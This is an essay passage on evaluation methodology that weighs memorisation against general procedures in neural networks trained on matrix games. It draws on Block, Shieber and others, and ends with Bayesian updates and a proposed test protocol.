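Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, based a reply to Block on this limit. Suppose a tester draws questions at random from a very large set and keeps them secret. A machine that can answer less than half of the set has a chance below e^(−k/16) of answering three-quarters of k questions correctly, which is 4 per cent for 50 questions and 0.2 per cent for 100. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the machine can answer at least half of the set, including questions that nobody asked. A memorising machine would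 need stored answers to those as well, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber calculated that even a memory using the whole accessible universe would run out after about 140 words. His later calculation, summarised in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduced the limit to a few seconds of conversation.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes a similar point with sums. A book that listed the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A short book could teach digit-by-digit addition, but anyone who followed it would really be adding.

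Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training them on random data, which contain no rule to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of small transformers. At the higher figure, the 9-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained could hold about 32 billion bits. Their generator can produce about 320 billion games with three actions per player, so the model could not store even one bit for each game.

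The argument fails for games with two actions. There are only 130,321 such games, and at the same rate, the 58.2 million parameters that Nie and colleagues adjusted could hold about 1,600 bits for each one.

A lenient pass mark also lets a much smaller table succeed. Such a table could round every payoff to the nearest multiple of three and store one equilibrium for each rounded game. With three actions it needs 7⁹ entries, about 40 million, which would fit in the model. Rounding moves no payoff by more than 1, so the stored answer's exploitability in the real game is at most 2. The answer is certain to pass at 0.10 whenever the payoffs span more than 10, as they do in about 96 per cent of random three-action games. With four actions the table would need 33 trillion entries, about a thousand for every bit the model can store. Limited storage therefore rules out memorisation much more firmly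 in the larger games.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a different reply to Block. An automatic process could turn an intelligent program into a giant table, and McDermott sees no reason to grant the program a mind but deny the table one. Even if this view is right, a table of games compiled by a perfect solver would not transfer to the next size up, because it would have no entries for games of that size.

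### Failures despite a working procedure

Block also considers the objection that people, unlike his machine, could continue a conversation indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and no distractions. He accepts this, but points out that it is a claim about people's internal mechanisms and not only their behaviour.

Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely actual behaviour meets it. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method is competent on this definition, while one that looks up its sums in a giant table is not. They describe three ways in which a competent model can fail:

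- The test demands an unrelated skill. In one dispute over letter puzzles, models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics saw a lack of general reasoning, while defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly.
- The model has too little computation available, for example because it must answer without written working.
- Another mechanism interferes. Small networks trained on modular addition can form a general circuit while memorised answers still lower their test scores, until further training removes the memorised answers.

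In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that models scored lower on tests with heavier demands across four kinds of task, including analogies and judgements of grammar. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Comparing a small and a large model on a demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in what they have learned.

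In a more recent example, Foster measured how much an opponent fitted to a model's past choices could gain in matching pennies, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Access to a randomiser cut this gain from 21.5 to 3.9 per cent for Qwen3.8 27B and from 56.2 to 13.7 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Much of these two models' weakness seems to have been difficulty choosing unpredictably rather than difficulty working out the right mix of choices. For Gemma 4 31B the gain fell from 24.1 to 11.1 per cent, but the confidence bounds show that the model remained exploitable.

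A tester who applied the distinction freely could excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a limit: after a failure, a tester may still credit a model with an ability if another plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a lack of that ability does. The explanation should also predict which change will restore the score. For example, if a model fails because it cannot write twelve probabilities in the required format, it should succeed when a program handles the formatting. Nie and colleagues applied this caution to Qwen3-32B, which solved about 1 per cent of their games without training. Only 8 per cent of its answers were readable, so they did not treat the score as a measure of reasoning.

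### Models that differ behind equal scores

The weakest premise is usually that nothing else explains the score. A model can pass through uniform play, a narrow procedure or lenient marking, and it can fail because of a preference for the other player's welfare.

Equally successful training runs can also produce different rules, a problem called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested models for particular weaknesses in image recognition, medicine and language processing. The models did equally well on familiar data, but those that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the training seed, often performed differently on these tests.

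A fault caused by misleading training data should appear in every run, so if the runs disagree, the data probably fit several rules and chance determined which one each run learned. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend contrastive tests, which compare a model's answers on matched versions of the same input. Comparing answers on a game and an altered version of it can reveal the effect of a particular change, which an average over a new distribution can hide.

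Underspecification is more serious in some settings than in others. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of changes in real-world data, reported an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 percentage points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 on familiar data, after leaving out two datasets with especially small test groups. The difference may be small because the benchmark's developers provided training data from several sources and used unfamiliar data to select models. A matrix-game model trained on several payoff distributions might also vary less between seeds than one trained only on whole numbers from −9 to 9.

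Agreement between runs does not prove that they learned the right rule, because every run may have learned the same narrow procedure. The best way to guard against this is to list specific other procedures the runs could have learned and include problems on which each gives a wrong answer.

### Whether transfer requires the right structure

The rival explanations would matter less if a model could transfer only by matching the structure of the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make nearly this claim in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data.

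Their simplest example is a network built from straight-line pieces and trained on x² between −3 and 3. It can approximate the curve closely there, but outside the interval it continues in a straight line. If that line has the slope of the curve at 3, the network returns 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The same kind of network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly, because that function is two straight lines. The training data must also contain the whole pattern. Even if a network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, it cannot learn all fifty from an interval that contains only three.

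The argument explains many failures, but it is less useful for interpreting a pass. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that when the correct outputs are bounded, a network's error can stay small even though it has learned nothing about the new region. Equilibrium probabilities are bounded in this way, because they always lie between 0 and 1. Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge that some networks drift towards a constant answer on very unfamiliar inputs. On large Gaussian games, a constant answer of equal probabilities is enough to pass the test.

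Networks trained to find shortest paths raise another difficulty. Their parameters only approximate those of Bellman-Ford, yet under the theorems described earlier, their errors stay proportionally small on graphs of any size. Rocha and colleagues could reply that these networks have the right structure because they add lengths and take minimums. The criterion would then include models that don't compute exact answers, and it would need to specify how much error it allows.

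A tester also has to reason back from a score to a structure. A model that had learned only three teeth of the zigzag would pass every test limited to those three.

### An update with illustrative numbers

A tester can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one result should change their beliefs. Suppose that before the test they give a general procedure a probability of 0.3, a narrow procedure 0.3 and a memorised mapping 0.4. Their chances of passing are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 respectively. A general procedure can fail through slips or output failures, and a memorised mapping can pass by luck.

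| | General | Narrow | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of passing | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Probability before × chance of passing | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| After a pass | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Probability before × chance of failing | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| After a failure | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The three products for a pass add up to 0.44, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. A pass nearly rules out memorisation, because a general procedure is sixteen times as likely to pass. It is only weak evidence for the general procedure over the narrow one, which is three-quarters as likely to pass.

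Another test of the same kind would add little evidence, since a narrow procedure that handles one set of games will probably handle the next. A different kind of test, which a narrow procedure passes only 20 per cent of the time, would provide much more. If the model passes this test too and the other chances stay the same, the probability of a general procedure rises to 0.84, leaving 0.16 for a narrow one.

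Controls also make failures more informative. If better formatting and more room for working raise a general procedure's chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.95, the probability that the model has learned such a procedure is 0.03 after a failure, instead of 0.11.

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true. A model with both a general circuit and memorised answers that interfere with it does not fit neatly into any column.

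### How the tester's choices change the odds

The chance that a memorised mapping passes also depends on how the tester selects and scores the problems. A mapping with a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. If the tester runs all ten and reports only the best result, that result is much weaker evidence than it appears.

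On games with sparse payoffs, Nie and colleagues' answer-trained model solved all the 8×8 games and 97 per cent of the 10×10 ones. Uniform play solved 83 per cent of the 8×8 games and all the 10×10 ones, so the model's high scores alone don't show excellent transfer.

Foster states that the exploitability analyses "were defined after reading replies", so readers know they were not planned. Foster chose the opponent's best action using half of each model's replies and measured the gain on the other half, so a chance pattern in the first half would not inflate the result.

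Counting the best of several attempts makes a pass weaker evidence. With four independent attempts, the chances of passing in the example become 0.998 for the general procedure, 0.97 for the narrow one and 0.19 for memorisation. After a pass, their probabilities are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, so the test no longer separates the general procedure from the narrow one. The scorer also needs to know which attempt is best, and a player in a real game would not know this.

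Scores from small samples are noisy. For 50 games, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, √(0.5 × 0.5/50), so the usual 95 per cent interval extends about 14 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 625 games.

Testing on more games does not make up for having few seeds. When Nie and colleagues increased their 5×5 test from 50 to 150 games, the reward-trained model's average rose from 37 to 42 per cent, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 22 to 18 points.

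Published tests can also enter the training data of later models. Nie and colleagues generated all their evaluation games from one fixed random seed, so anyone with the code can reproduce them. Suppose a leak raises a memorised mapping's chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.7. After a pass, the probability that the model uses a memorised mapping is still 0.40, the same as before the test. Shieber's argument also requires random and secret questions. He compares breaking this rule to a "cooked demo", in which the tester asks only questions the machine can handle and outside observers cannot tell.

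### A protocol that combines both tests

The following protocol is for a model trained on zero-sum games with two or three actions per player and whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9.

1. **Plan.** Before running the model, write down the domain, such as all games with up to eight actions and payoffs from −99 to 99. List the rivals: uniform play, cautious pure strategies, the short saddle-point method and the stored answer to each original game. Set the pass mark at 0.05, which removes the guarantee that the rounded lookup table enjoyed at 0.10.
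2. **Draw the games.** Once training has finished, use a new, secret random seed to draw 400 games for each of four conditions: familiar size and payoffs, new payoffs only, larger size only, and both changes together. The standard error of each score is then at most 2.5 points.
3. **Add matched versions.** Reorder and rescale each game to make a version with the same answer apart from the relabelling. Make another version by changing payoffs until the old answer scores at least 0.10. Report the random sample as a whole, then report separately the games on which every rival fails.
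4. **Run the controls.** Pad small games with slightly worse copies of existing actions. Also give the model a finished list of eight probabilities and ask it to return the list in the required format.
5. **Score the answers.** Use the exploitability of the first readable attempt at each game, and count unreadable answers separately. Repeat the test with more room for written working.
6. **Repeat the training.** Use at least five training seeds and publish the result for each. Anyone who repeats the study should draw new games.

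Someone testing an existing language model cannot change its training seed and does not know which games are familiar to it. The tester can use famous games in place of ones known to be familiar, and can try several wordings of the prompt to see how stable the result is, though this does not show whether another training run would give the same result.

The plan should also fix how to interpret the main patterns:

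| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Repeats the old answer after payoff changes that make it wrong | Memorised mapping |
| Handles changed payoffs at familiar sizes but fails larger games, although it can copy long lists | Narrow procedure, or errors that build up in longer calculations |
| Cannot copy the list of probabilities | Output failure, with no conclusion about the procedure |
| Passes all four conditions, including the games on which every rival fails | General procedure within the tested domain, or a rival missing from the list |
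| Succeeds with some training seeds and fails with others | A property of particular runs, not of the training method |

If someone later proposes another rival procedure, the tester can generate games on which that procedure gives the wrong answer and add them to the test. Mazes with loops served this purpose for the two maze solvers that Knutson and colleagues studied. The better solver had shown no faults in earlier tests that varied only maze size.
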